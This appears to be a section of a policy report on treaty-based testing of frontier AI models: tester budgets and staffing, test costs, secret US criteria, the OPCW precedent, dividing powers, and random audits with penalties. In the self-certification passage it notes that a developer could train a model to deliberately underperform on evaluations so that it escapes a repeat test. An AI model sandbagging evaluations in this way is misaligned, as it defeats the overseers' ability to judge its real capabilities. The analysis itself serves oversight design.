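Britain's AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests powerful models, according to NDTV Profit. AISI reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to Britain's public supercomputers, and it studies cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, AI that acts without supervision, and AI's influence on people's opinions. The government announced another £120 million for it on 24 October 2026, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three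 years, that would raise its yearly budget by about 60%. AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models since late 2023, according to the think tank CEPA, or roughly 11 a year.

CAISI, its American counterpart, has far less money. Congress gave CAISI's parent agency $55 million for AI work in the 2026 fiscal year and allocated $10 million of that to CAISI, according to a letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP puts CAISI's total closer to $15 million because it includes part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP also estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so $10 million would pay for 28 people if CAISI bought nothing else. Its leadership has also been unstable. CAISI's director was fired within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff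 at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

CAISI may get more money. The White House requested $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, while IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte puts the need close to $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June the House Science Committee advanced his bill, which would write CAISI into law and authorise funding. A separate bill from Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley would authorise $100 million. If that covered a single year, CAISI's budget would be slightly larger than AISI's current yearly budget. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

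The EU's AI Office has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, demand access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The unit that oversees the most advanced models had 36 people just before then, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported an earlier European Commission count of more than 40, most with technical backgrounds. The policy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, but the unit will share them with another, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

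Filling those posts may be harder than paying for them. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The AI Office has advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A treaty probably can't rely on several hundred more people turning down much higher pay.

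Smaller institutes have enough money for specialised work. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute in 2024. Singapore based its institute on a research centre it had founded in 2022 with S$50 million. Neither sum would pay for thorough tests of every leading model.

Most states have no institute. Together, CEPA and The New York Times name 14 countries that have one, including China, India, Brazil and Kenya. If all 193 members of the United Nations joined a treaty, 179 would have no institute. The AI Office serves 25 of those, which leaves 154 with neither a national nor a regional tester. If only the G20's 19 member countries joined, seven would have neither: Argentina, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

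### What one coverage test costs

Running the model is often the cheaper part of testing. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test caps spending at $300 per problem for each model, or $20,400 across its 68 mathematics problems, and by September 2026 all attempts had cost more than $220,000 in total. A long agent task can be cheap to run. GPT-6 Astra's median cost for a success on AISI's Zero Energy network was $429, so ten such runs would cost about $4,300.

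The bill grows when testers try to find the model's limit. If a first round costs c and the tester doubles the budget k times, the total is

c × (2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)

With c at $20,400, the total is $142,800 after two doublings and $632,400 after four. The last round costs more than all the earlier ones together, so a tester that stops early to save money may miss the most informative round.

If a coverage test has three parts, on hacking, biology and AI research, and each needs two doublings, the model runs would cost $428,400. Twelve technical staff working for 30 days would add about one person-year of work, or about $350,000 at IFP's rate. The total would be a little under $800,000. This is a rough estimate, and it leaves out laboratory experiments, which could make the biology part much more expensive.

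Human baselines come on top. A time horizon means little until skilled people have done the same tasks, and AISI's 32-step network attack takes a skilled hacker about 20 hours. At $350,000 for a year of 2,000 working hours, an hour costs $175, so one attempt at that attack would cost $3,500. A set of 50 tasks that each take a working week, with three people attempting each one, would cost

50 × 3 × 40 × $175 = $1.05 million

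Testers could use the same baselines for many models, but only while the tasks stay difficult for them. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the tasks will have to be eight times as long after a year. Each person would then need eight weeks for one task, and the set would cost $8.4 million. Testers will probably have to rely on expert guesses about how long people would take, and a state that loses a close ruling will dispute those guesses.

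A treaty tester should budget for new tests every year. OpenAI recently retired two of the tests behind its High cyber rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, about seven months after giving the rating. IFP is more optimistic and expects evaluations to run for many years before they need major updates, which would let staff move from building tests to running them.

### How many models, and how fast

Epoch AI counts 17 changes at the top of its capability index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed there for about seven weeks. The American order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before a limited release. If a treaty tester got the same 30 days only after release, testing would take about three fifths of the median leader's time at the top. A second team that started after the first finished would report after 60 days, when a newer model would usually have taken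 the lead. The two teams should therefore work at the same time, although this means paying for some second tests that prove unnecessary.

Testers can find that a model is covered in much less than 30 days, because they can stop once it has shown the dangerous ability. AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Testers would need the full 30 days mainly for models that score low.

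A treaty tester would have to test many more models than the 17 that reached the top of Epoch's index, because a model in second place can still be dangerous. Suppose eight developers, five American and three Chinese, build models near the threshold, and each year every developer releases two new models and three updates that might change a score, such as further training or a better harness. The tester would then have to give 40 verdicts a year. That may be a low estimate, because OpenAI released at least five models between February and November 2026, and Anthropic released more.

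If an update needs half the work of a new model, and a quarter of all this work needs repeating by a second team, the yearly load in full tests is

8 × (2 + 3 × ½) × 1.25 = 35

Each full test takes about one person-year. If staff spend half their time testing and the other half building tests and studying new methods, the tester needs 70 technical people. The tests would cost about $27 million, the remaining staff time $12 million, and one set of human baselines for each of the three parts $3 million. The total is roughly $43 million a year, or about half of AISI's budget, excluding management, buildings and security.

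| Tester | Technical staff | Full tests a year at half their time |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 100 | 50 |
| EU AI Office's unit for advanced models | 36 at most | 18 |
| CAISI, if its $10 million all went on staff | 28 | 14 |
| Needed under these assumptions | 70 | 35 |

AISI could in principle do all the testing, but only by dropping much of its research and defensive work for the British government. The EU's unit and CAISI could each do half of it or less, and the EU's staff also have to enforce the rest of the law on these models.

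Reciprocal testing would split the work unevenly between the two rivals. Not counting second checks, China would have to run 17.5 full tests to cover the five American developers, and the United States 10.5 to cover the three Chinese ones. CAISI could in theory just about manage its share, but it would have no capacity left to test the American models, and other countries would get no tests of their own.

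The tester would also have to handle peaks in demand. With 40 releases a year and 30 days for each test, it would be testing about 3.3 models on an average day. If releases came at random, it would have six or more about 12% of the time. In practice they cluster, as in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI released Astra. A body staffed for the average would deliver its verdicts late whenever several companies needed them at once.

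### Pooling, fees and screening

Pooling would save the most work. If 14 institutes each tested every model, they would do 392 full tests a year, when 28 would be enough if no results were double-checked. They could instead divide the subjects, with one institute testing hacking and another biology. CEPA reports that Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards. Different risks also call for different experts. Pooling is an argument for national institutes under mutual recognition, because they keep their own staff and can start with the tests they already have. Its weakness is that AISI would do much of the work, and events in the summer of 2026 showed how easily Washington could interrupt AISI's access.

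Regional bodies would help states that could never afford an institute alone. If the 55 members of the African Union shared the $43 million cost equally, each would pay less than $800,000 a year. With five regional bodies, only ten pairs would need to trust each other's results, which also favours mutual recognition among fewer, stronger testers. However, if each body tested every model, the five would need 350 technical staff in total, which is hard to imagine while the EU struggles to hire a few dozen.

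Fees on developers suit an international body best, since it has no taxpayers of its own. Spread over 40 verdicts, $43 million comes to about $1.1 million each. That would be a small expense for OpenAI but could be a large one for a start-up or a university, so the fee should rise with the compute used in training. Since 1992, the United States has charged drug companies for reviewing their medicines, and in return the regulator works to deadlines. Critics of that system worry that the regulator comes to see the companies as customers.

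Compulsory fees from AI companies are still safer than gifts. HM Treasury says Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. This arrangement is probably harmless because the lab is meant to detect biological threats, but a body that tests models for a treaty should pay for its own computing.

Fees would also let an international body pay more than national civil services do, if its members agreed to a separate pay scale. Members may resist, because a body that paid twice as much would hire its first staff from their own institutes.

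Screening by compute reduces the number of models that need testing. It favours self-certification for the first step, because developers know how much compute they used and an auditor can check the figure against the developer's data-centre records. But the compute threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve, so more models would need testing, including many harmless ones.

How low it should go depends on what a missed model would cost. A test that costs C is worth running when

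p × H > C

where p is the chance that the test finds a dangerous model that would otherwise go free, and H is the harm this would prevent. If H is $1 billion and C is $800,000, the test pays for itself when p is above 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,250. On cost alone, then, the screen should be very low. Staff are the tighter limit, so a treaty could put a short automated test between the compute screen and the full one. Giving 200 models a single $20,400 round would cost about $4.1 million, and human testers could concentrate on those that scored near the threshold or behaved oddly.

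Self-certification could reduce the public tester's work further. If developers ran the full tests and the public tester repeated only a quarter of the work, it would do seven full tests a year instead of 35 and could manage with 14 technical staff. But many of the best models may score near the threshold, which would raise the share it had to repeat well above a quarter. A developer could also avoid a repeat test altogether by training its model to underperform, so the public tester would need to test some models that looked safe as well.

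An international body would have to hire its 70 people before it could do any of this. AISI recruited more than 100 in less than three years, but it could recruit from Google DeepMind's staff in London and its government wanted it to move quickly. The international body could start sooner by borrowing staff from AISI and other institutes for its first few years, although their governments would then have fewer people to check its early verdicts.

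## Legitimacy of the tester's verdict

A tester with enough staff, money and time can still reach a verdict that a government refuses to accept. Legitimacy here means a state's reasons, other than fear of punishment, for accepting a verdict that goes against it. A verdict can go against a state by applying the treaty to a model from one of its own companies, or by exempting a foreign model that the state considers dangerous.

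Suppose the tester rules that the treaty covers a French company's model. France might accept the verdict because it consented to this tester by ratifying a treaty that names it. It might also accept because it was fairly represented, with French officials helping to set the threshold on the same terms as everyone else. An open procedure would let France read the criteria and the transcripts and look for mistakes. France might also trust the tester's competence if other teams had repeated its earlier tests and got the same results.

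| Candidate | Consent | Fair representation | Open procedure | Proven competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Low: few states would agree to take a foreign company's word | Low: the company answers to its owners | Medium: it publishes system cards but chooses what to redact | High at eliciting abilities, unproven when a high score is costly |
| Home state's institute | Medium: other states must first agree to recognise it | Low: it answers to one government | High for AISI, low for the American order | Medium: AISI has a long record, most institutes have none |
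| Rival state's institute | High between the two rivals, low elsewhere | High between the two, none for others | Medium: both rivals read the transcripts, others probably don't | Medium: CAISI has tested open Chinese models, but closed ones are untried |
| International body | High for states that ratify | Depends on the voting rule | High if the treaty requires publication | Low at first, because it has no record |

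The international body scores best on every criterion except competence, which it could demonstrate by testing well-known models in public before it rules on any. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, though, because a government that suspects favouritism won't be reassured by the testers' skill, which could help them hide it.

### Secret criteria

The American order does worst on openness. Its framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the administration nor the companies had to release results or say whether they took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman did say his company had submitted Astra for review, and called the process "productive".

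The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain the secret US framework for evaluating AI models, the names of the companies involved and the framework's legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first released 132 pages, with nearly all the substance blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October it answered a narrower request by withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). No court seems to have ruled on the refusal, and the government seems to have released nothing since.

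According to the government's list of withheld records, the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The list also includes 28 messages to AI companies about which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. If Bot Mutiny describes these messages correctly, officials were already treating some model as covered five weeks before they finished writing the framework. However, the lawyers who compiled the list may have added the word "covered" afterwards.

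The government's grounds for secrecy have also changed. In August the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. A White House spokesperson said that being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. By October the government was withholding the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets.

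Some secrecy is reasonable, because a hacking task loses its value as a test once developers can train on it, and attackers would like to know which abilities worry the NSA most. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the reviews mainly give the government early knowledge of new capabilities, which could help its own cyber operations. That may well be right, but it would make the reviews an intelligence programme, and other governments have no reason to treat the results as a ruling on whether a model falls under a treaty.

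For a foreign government, the value of a "not covered" verdict depends on how often it thinks the tester clears dangerous models. After such a verdict, the chance that the model is dangerous is

p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × h)

where p is the chance before the test, m is the share of dangerous models that the tester clears, and h is the share of harmless ones that it clears. Suppose p is 0.5 and h is 0.9. If the foreign government can read the criteria and is satisfied that m is 0.1, the verdict lowers the chance of danger from 50% to 10%. If it can't read them and suspects that the tester would clear 60% of dangerous American models, the chance falls only to 40%.

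A secret verdict can still persuade people when it hurts the government that gives it. If Washington ruled that an American model was covered by the treaty, hurting its own industry, few foreign governments would need to see the test. But a secret American finding against a Chinese model would not convince Beijing, and other countries would have reason for caution too. In February 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had banned weapons, relying on intelligence that most members couldn't check, and its main claims were wrong.

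Other states could probably accept secret test questions, but only if the criteria were public. Students accept an exam they haven't seen if they know the syllabus, the pass mark and how to appeal. A treaty tester could likewise publish its threshold, scoring rule and test harness, keep its current tasks secret, and release them once they become too easy for new models. AISI already shares methods and findings through Inspect, its open-source testing platform. CEPA contrasts this with the classified American assessments, which it says other governments don't want to depend on.

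### States that buy models but don't build them

Publication helps a state check a verdict but gives it no say in the standard. In MIRI's draft agreement, the council that oversees the tester starts with only two members, the United States and China. Companies in these countries build most of the models near any likely threshold, so the two states would carry most of the duties, and a treaty without their consent would restrict very little. But they have only about a fifth of the world's people. Other countries would suffer if the council exempted a model that criminals then used against their hospitals, and they would lose a useful product if it restricted a harmless one. The two rivals could also trade exemptions, each overlooking one of the other's models, and no other state would be on the council to object.

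Many of these states have asked for a larger role. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, whose members include Brazil, India, South Africa and Indonesia as well as China and Russia, called for global AI governance centred on the UN that also serves developing countries. By October 2026 the EU and 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had backed the call for frontier controls led by Norway and Finland, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). These calls are mostly statements of principle and don't settle who would rule on a particular model.

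China presents itself as an advocate for such countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 holds that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system. It supports an international institution under the UN and proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. States left out of Western initiatives may find this attractive, but Washington and Beijing would equally distrust a tester based in the other's territory. China has also entered a bilateral dialogue with the United States, so the buying states shouldn't assume it would give up a veto for their sake.

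The UN's institutions involve more countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve as individuals, with no more than two from any one country. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all governments, with sessions planned in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses existing research rather than testing models, and its mandate excludes military AI.

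When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Most states that buy AI therefore support the panel, but the United States, whose companies lead the field, does not. As a tester, the panel would be far more representative than MIRI's council but much less likely to get access to GPT-6 Astra.

Giving the buying states a vote on every model might protect them less than they expect. Many have nobody who could read the test transcripts, and the seller's government could pressure their delegates. A share in setting the threshold and the right to demand a second test would probably protect them better.

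### Britain as "honest broker"

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered to bring the two groups together. He told the UN in September 2026 that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker", LBC reported. He promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. Britain also wants to use the presidency to encourage talks between the United States and China, according to Báo Mới's *Anh muốn đưa quản trị AI thành trọng tâm*.

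Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. Small working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reported. That method would give states a common standard but leave rulings to national regulators, so it fits mutual recognition better than a single international tester.

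On 30 November, Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He told a parliamentary committee that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom" and that independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also admitted that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

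The G20 has some advantages as a setting. Brazil, India and Indonesia have all led it recently, so it isn't only a club of AI producers. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. This is modest evidence of goodwill, because rivalry is easy to leave out of a communiqué. The G20's 2019 AI principles are not binding, and no member has had to accept a ruling against its own company.

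Britain is more convincing as a broker than as a tester. CEPA argues that London is the best place for an independent review after the next AI scare, since both Washington and Brussels respect AISI. But it also attributes the institute's strong partnership with the US government to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, and that tie would worry China. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, can imagine it sharing warnings with China about a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. But a government would find it much easier to accept such a warning than a ruling that restricts one of its own companies. Britain also can't guarantee a test of an American model, as Washington's request to withhold models from AISI showed.

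### Expertise and the chemical weapons inspectors

The OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, has the laboratories, independent inspectors and long record that an AI tester would lack. Its findings have still not always been accepted, which suggests that expertise is not enough to win acceptance.

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain then requested technical assistance under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018). OPCW inspectors collected their own environmental and medical samples and sent them to four designated laboratories, which confirmed the British identification. No member state took part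 in the technical work, according to OPCW's *Salisbury incident*. Britain asked the OPCW to send the full report to every member state and publish the summary. The inspectors did not say who had used the poison.

Russia denied responsibility and attacked the investigation. It had already proposed a joint inquiry, which the OPCW's Executive Council rejected by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. After the report came out, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical in the samples, the incapacitating agent BZ. The OPCW explained that a chemical used to make BZ was in a control sample it had sent to check the laboratories' accuracy. The organisation could answer the charge because it had kept good records, but Russia didn't change its position.

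The finding may not have changed many minds among Britain's supporters either. More than 20 governments had expelled Russian diplomats before the OPCW reported, because they trusted Britain's evidence. But the case had a lasting effect on the treaty. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In November 2019 they agreed by consensus, with Russia's support, to add Novichok agents to the treaty's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals.

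The power to name attackers mattered because the last team to hold it no longer existed. That team, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and later that year Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. The OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team did not need the Security Council's approval. It combined witness interviews, laboratory results, remnants of munitions and satellite images, and blamed someone only when it had "reasonable grounds to believe" they were responsible.

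Syria refused to cooperate with the OPCW's investigation team. In April 2020 the team nevertheless concluded that Syria's air force had carried out three chemical attacks in 2017, and a year later it blamed Syrian forces for a chlorine attack on Saraqib in February 2018. The UK government counted the Saraqib report as the eighth authoritative finding of chemical weapons use. Syria and Russia rejected the findings and argued that the convention gave the OPCW no power to assign blame. Better chemical evidence can't answer that objection, because it is about what states consented to.

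The OPCW also damaged its own standing when its 2019 report on an attack in Douma left out an engineering assessment in which one of its inspectors disagreed with the conclusion. After the assessment leaked, Russia and Syria used it to discredit the whole investigation, although the new team later found Syria's air force responsible for Douma as well. An AI tester should publish serious dissent together with its verdict.

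In April 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. President Bashar al-Assad's government never accepted the findings, despite new evidence, and it fell in December 2024. By July 2025 its successor was working with the OPCW to deal with what remained of the weapons programme, and Britain was paying part of the cost, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

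### Verdicts that nobody can veto

Defenders of a veto can point to Russia and China. Russia couldn't block the OPCW's findings, so it rejected them, and it used its veto to end the joint OPCW-UN investigation. China dismissed a 2016 arbitration ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. If powerful states obey only the verdicts they can block, a treaty without a veto would only appear to control them.

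A powerful state will sometimes obey a ruling against it when defying it would do more harm than complying. In November 2003 the World Trade Organization's appeals court ruled against American tariffs on steel, and the United States could not veto the decision. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs the next month, when the EU was ready to put tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. AI is a harder case, though, because a government that believes its lead in AI could decide the next war would put up with much higher tariffs.

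Other countries can also act on a verdict that the losing state rejects, whereas a veto would leave them without one. After the findings on Syria, most of the OPCW members that voted supported suspending Syria's voting rights, despite Russian opposition. Countries could likewise refuse to buy an AI model that its home state had wrongly exempted, or demand extra safeguards first. This would work best against smaller producers. OPCW members did not suspend Russia's voting rights after the Salisbury poisoning, and many countries would find it hard to give up American models.

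If the United States and China still refuse to join without a veto, negotiators could limit the veto to the restrictions that follow from a verdict and require the tester to publish its findings even when a country uses it. Washington could block a pause on an American model, but other governments would still know what the model can do.

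## Dividing the decision among several bodies

A treaty already divides the decision between two bodies if one publishes a finding that no government can veto and the other decides the restrictions by political vote. It could divide the decision further, because none of the four candidates is the best choice for every step. A developer is good at drawing out its model's abilities but has a strong reason to declare the model exempt. A rival state would look hard for dangers, but others would doubt its findings.

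Other industries divide this work too. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a review of nine auditing systems by Stein and colleagues. Government bodies, or private auditors they appointed, did more of the testing and judging where risks were high and information was sensitive. The review also found that too much government involvement might make a system less efficient, which is a reason to leave some of the work with developers.

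The table shows one possible division of the six powers.

| Power | Developer | Home state's institute | Rival state's institute | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring notification | Declares each model | Enforces the duty under national law | Can report a missing model | Keeps the register |
| Choosing the test | Suggests a harness for its model | Votes on the test | Votes on the test | Publishes the criteria |
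| Running the test | Runs it first | Runs the official test | Repeats it only after a challenge | Repeats it for a random sample |
| Reading the raw results | Its own model's | All those from its own developers | Those of a challenged model | All |
| Ruling on coverage | No role | No role | No role | Compares the score with the threshold |
| Reviewing the ruling | Can appeal | Can appeal | Can challenge | Defends its ruling before an outside panel |

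The institutes would vote on the test before any particular model was under review. The international body would both issue rulings and conduct audits, so it shouldn't also hear complaints about its own work. A panel of experts from states with no stake in the model would hear those complaints.

Scholefield and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 order on AI and California's vetoed bill SB 1047 each left revisions of the compute threshold to a separate agency.

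Choosing a test is harder to separate from running it. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some elicitation methods have to be developed by trial and error on the model itself, which can require as much access as running the test. Institutes that voted on a test without access to the model would therefore have to leave much of the elicitation to whoever ran it. The treaty could set a minimum elicitation effort, for example by requiring testers to keep doubling the token budget until the score stops rising.

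### How the EU classifies a model

The AI Act is the fullest working example of a divided procedure. Its equivalent of a covered model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. Article 52 contains most of the procedure, Article 90 covers alerts from a panel of scientists, and Article 92 covers evaluations.

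| Step | Who acts | Article | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Provider | 52(1) | Two weeks after the model meets the criterion, or after it becomes known that it will |
| Argue that the model is not covered | Provider | 52(2) | With the notification |
| Reject weak arguments | Commission | 52(3) | None |
| Send an alert | Scientific panel | 90 | None |
| Designate a model | Commission, alone or after an alert | 52(4) | None |
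| Evaluate a model | AI Office, after consulting the member states' AI Board | 92 | The access request sets one |
| Ask for reassessment | Provider of a designated model | 52(5) | No earlier than six months after the designation, or after a decision to keep it |
| Publish the list of covered models | Commission | 52(6) | None, but the list must stay up to date |

A provider often has to notify the Commission before the model exists. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider should estimate the training compute before the main training run starts and report the figure to two significant digits. Later training by the same provider counts towards the same model, so a company can't restart the count by renaming an update.

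A provider that argues its model isn't covered must prove that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark results. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. This is a good rule for a treaty to copy, because a slow ruling then burdens the developer rather than the public. A provider that wins an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

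The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include benchmark results, autonomy, the tools a model can use and its reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Reach would be of little use as a criterion in a treaty about dangerous capabilities, since a model that only one ministry can use can be just as dangerous.

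The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a majority of members, at least 31, must agree to an alert. That may be too many for a warning that only starts an inquiry. Others can also report concerns through channels the Commission has opened for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

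In the EU, testing usually comes after classification. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its provider is meeting its obligations, or to investigate the risks of a model already classified as posing systemic risk. But if the scientific panel reports that an unlisted model meets the criteria for that class, Article 90 lets the Commission use the same powers to check the report.

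The European Commission's evaluators can get much better access than AISI gets by asking. *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, which would probably raise questions about several of the best-qualified people.

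A treaty should not copy the whole procedure, for two reasons. First, the procedure defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and the guidelines confirm that this level is not fixed. A model that could cripple a hospital network today could be just as able to do so in 2029, when it will be far behind the most advanced models and might no longer meet the definition. A treaty about danger needs a threshold that changes only when the level of danger changes.

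The European Commission holds most of the powers. It can revise the threshold, evaluate the model, classify it, reassess its own designation and fine the provider. The panel can only advise and warn, although providers can take the Commission to court. EU members accept this from an institution they have built up over decades. The United States and China share no such institution, so a treaty between them would have to divide the powers more evenly.

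### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security and independent outside evaluations, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

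These requests concern how companies meet their duties, not whether a model belongs in the class. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can begin an evaluation. It is unclear whether the AI Office has done so, or whether the Commission has designated a model or accepted a provider's argument for exemption. The law is still being phased in, and providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

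### One model from declaration to audit

A treaty could divide the decision among the developer, a national institute and an international body. In an imaginary case, a South Korean company trains a model called Larch, and the treaty covers models that score 50 or more on the agreed test. The company registers the hash of the weights, runs the test and declares a score of 44, which puts Larch outside the treaty. South Korea's institute then has 30 days to run the official test, and it gets 47. The international body checks the record and rules that Larch is not covered, and the company releases it.

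The international body decides whether to audit only at this point. It combines Larch's hash with the numbers from a public lottery drawn that evening and reduces the result to a single digit. If the digit is 0 or 1, a 20% chance, the body tests Larch itself, much as nuclear inspectors check what states declare. Nobody can predict or rig the outcome, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

The auditors test Larch with a larger token budget than the institute used and get a score of 55. They also find a run with a score of 53 that the company never registered. The company has 21 days to respond, the minimum that the EU allows for answering preliminary findings. The outside panel confirms that the treaty covers Larch and that the declaration was false.

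If the lottery had not selected Larch, another state could still have challenged the ruling, perhaps because the institute's token budget looked small. But a challenge, unlike a random audit, requires some reason for suspicion, and the record of a well-hidden falsehood may not provide one.

### How large the penalty must be

Audits catch a false declaration only if the body picks the model and its test then exposes the error. If it samples 20% of models and the test catches 80% of errors, the chance is

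0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

or 16% for each model. This assumes the worst case, in which the home institute misses the error and nobody challenges the ruling. At those odds, a penalty F deters a developer that would gain G only if

F > G / 0.16 = 6.25 × G

If Larch's company gains $200 million by staying outside the treaty, the penalty must exceed $1.25 billion. Sampling more models would reduce the penalty needed. The costs below assume 40 declarations a year and $800,000 for each audit.

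| Share of models sampled | Chance of catching a false declaration | Penalty must exceed | Yearly cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 12.5 times the gain | $3 million |
| 20% | 16% | 6.25 times the gain | $6 million |
| 50% | 40% | 2.5 times the gain | $16 million |
| 100% | 80% | 1.25 times the gain | $32 million |

With a 16% chance of detection, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover has an expected cost of 0.48% of turnover, or less than two days' sales. The fine would not deter a large company that expected to gain more than that from a false declaration. The EU can also keep a model off its market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), which is probably the bigger threat.

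Catching one falsehood could also expose earlier ones. A developer that lies about five models has a

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

chance of at least one detection. If the body then retested the developer's other models and exposed all five, a penalty of about 1.7 times the gain on each would be enough. The EU can fine a provider up to five years after the conduct, and a treaty could allow the same. This does nothing to deter a company that plans to lie only once, about its most valuable model.

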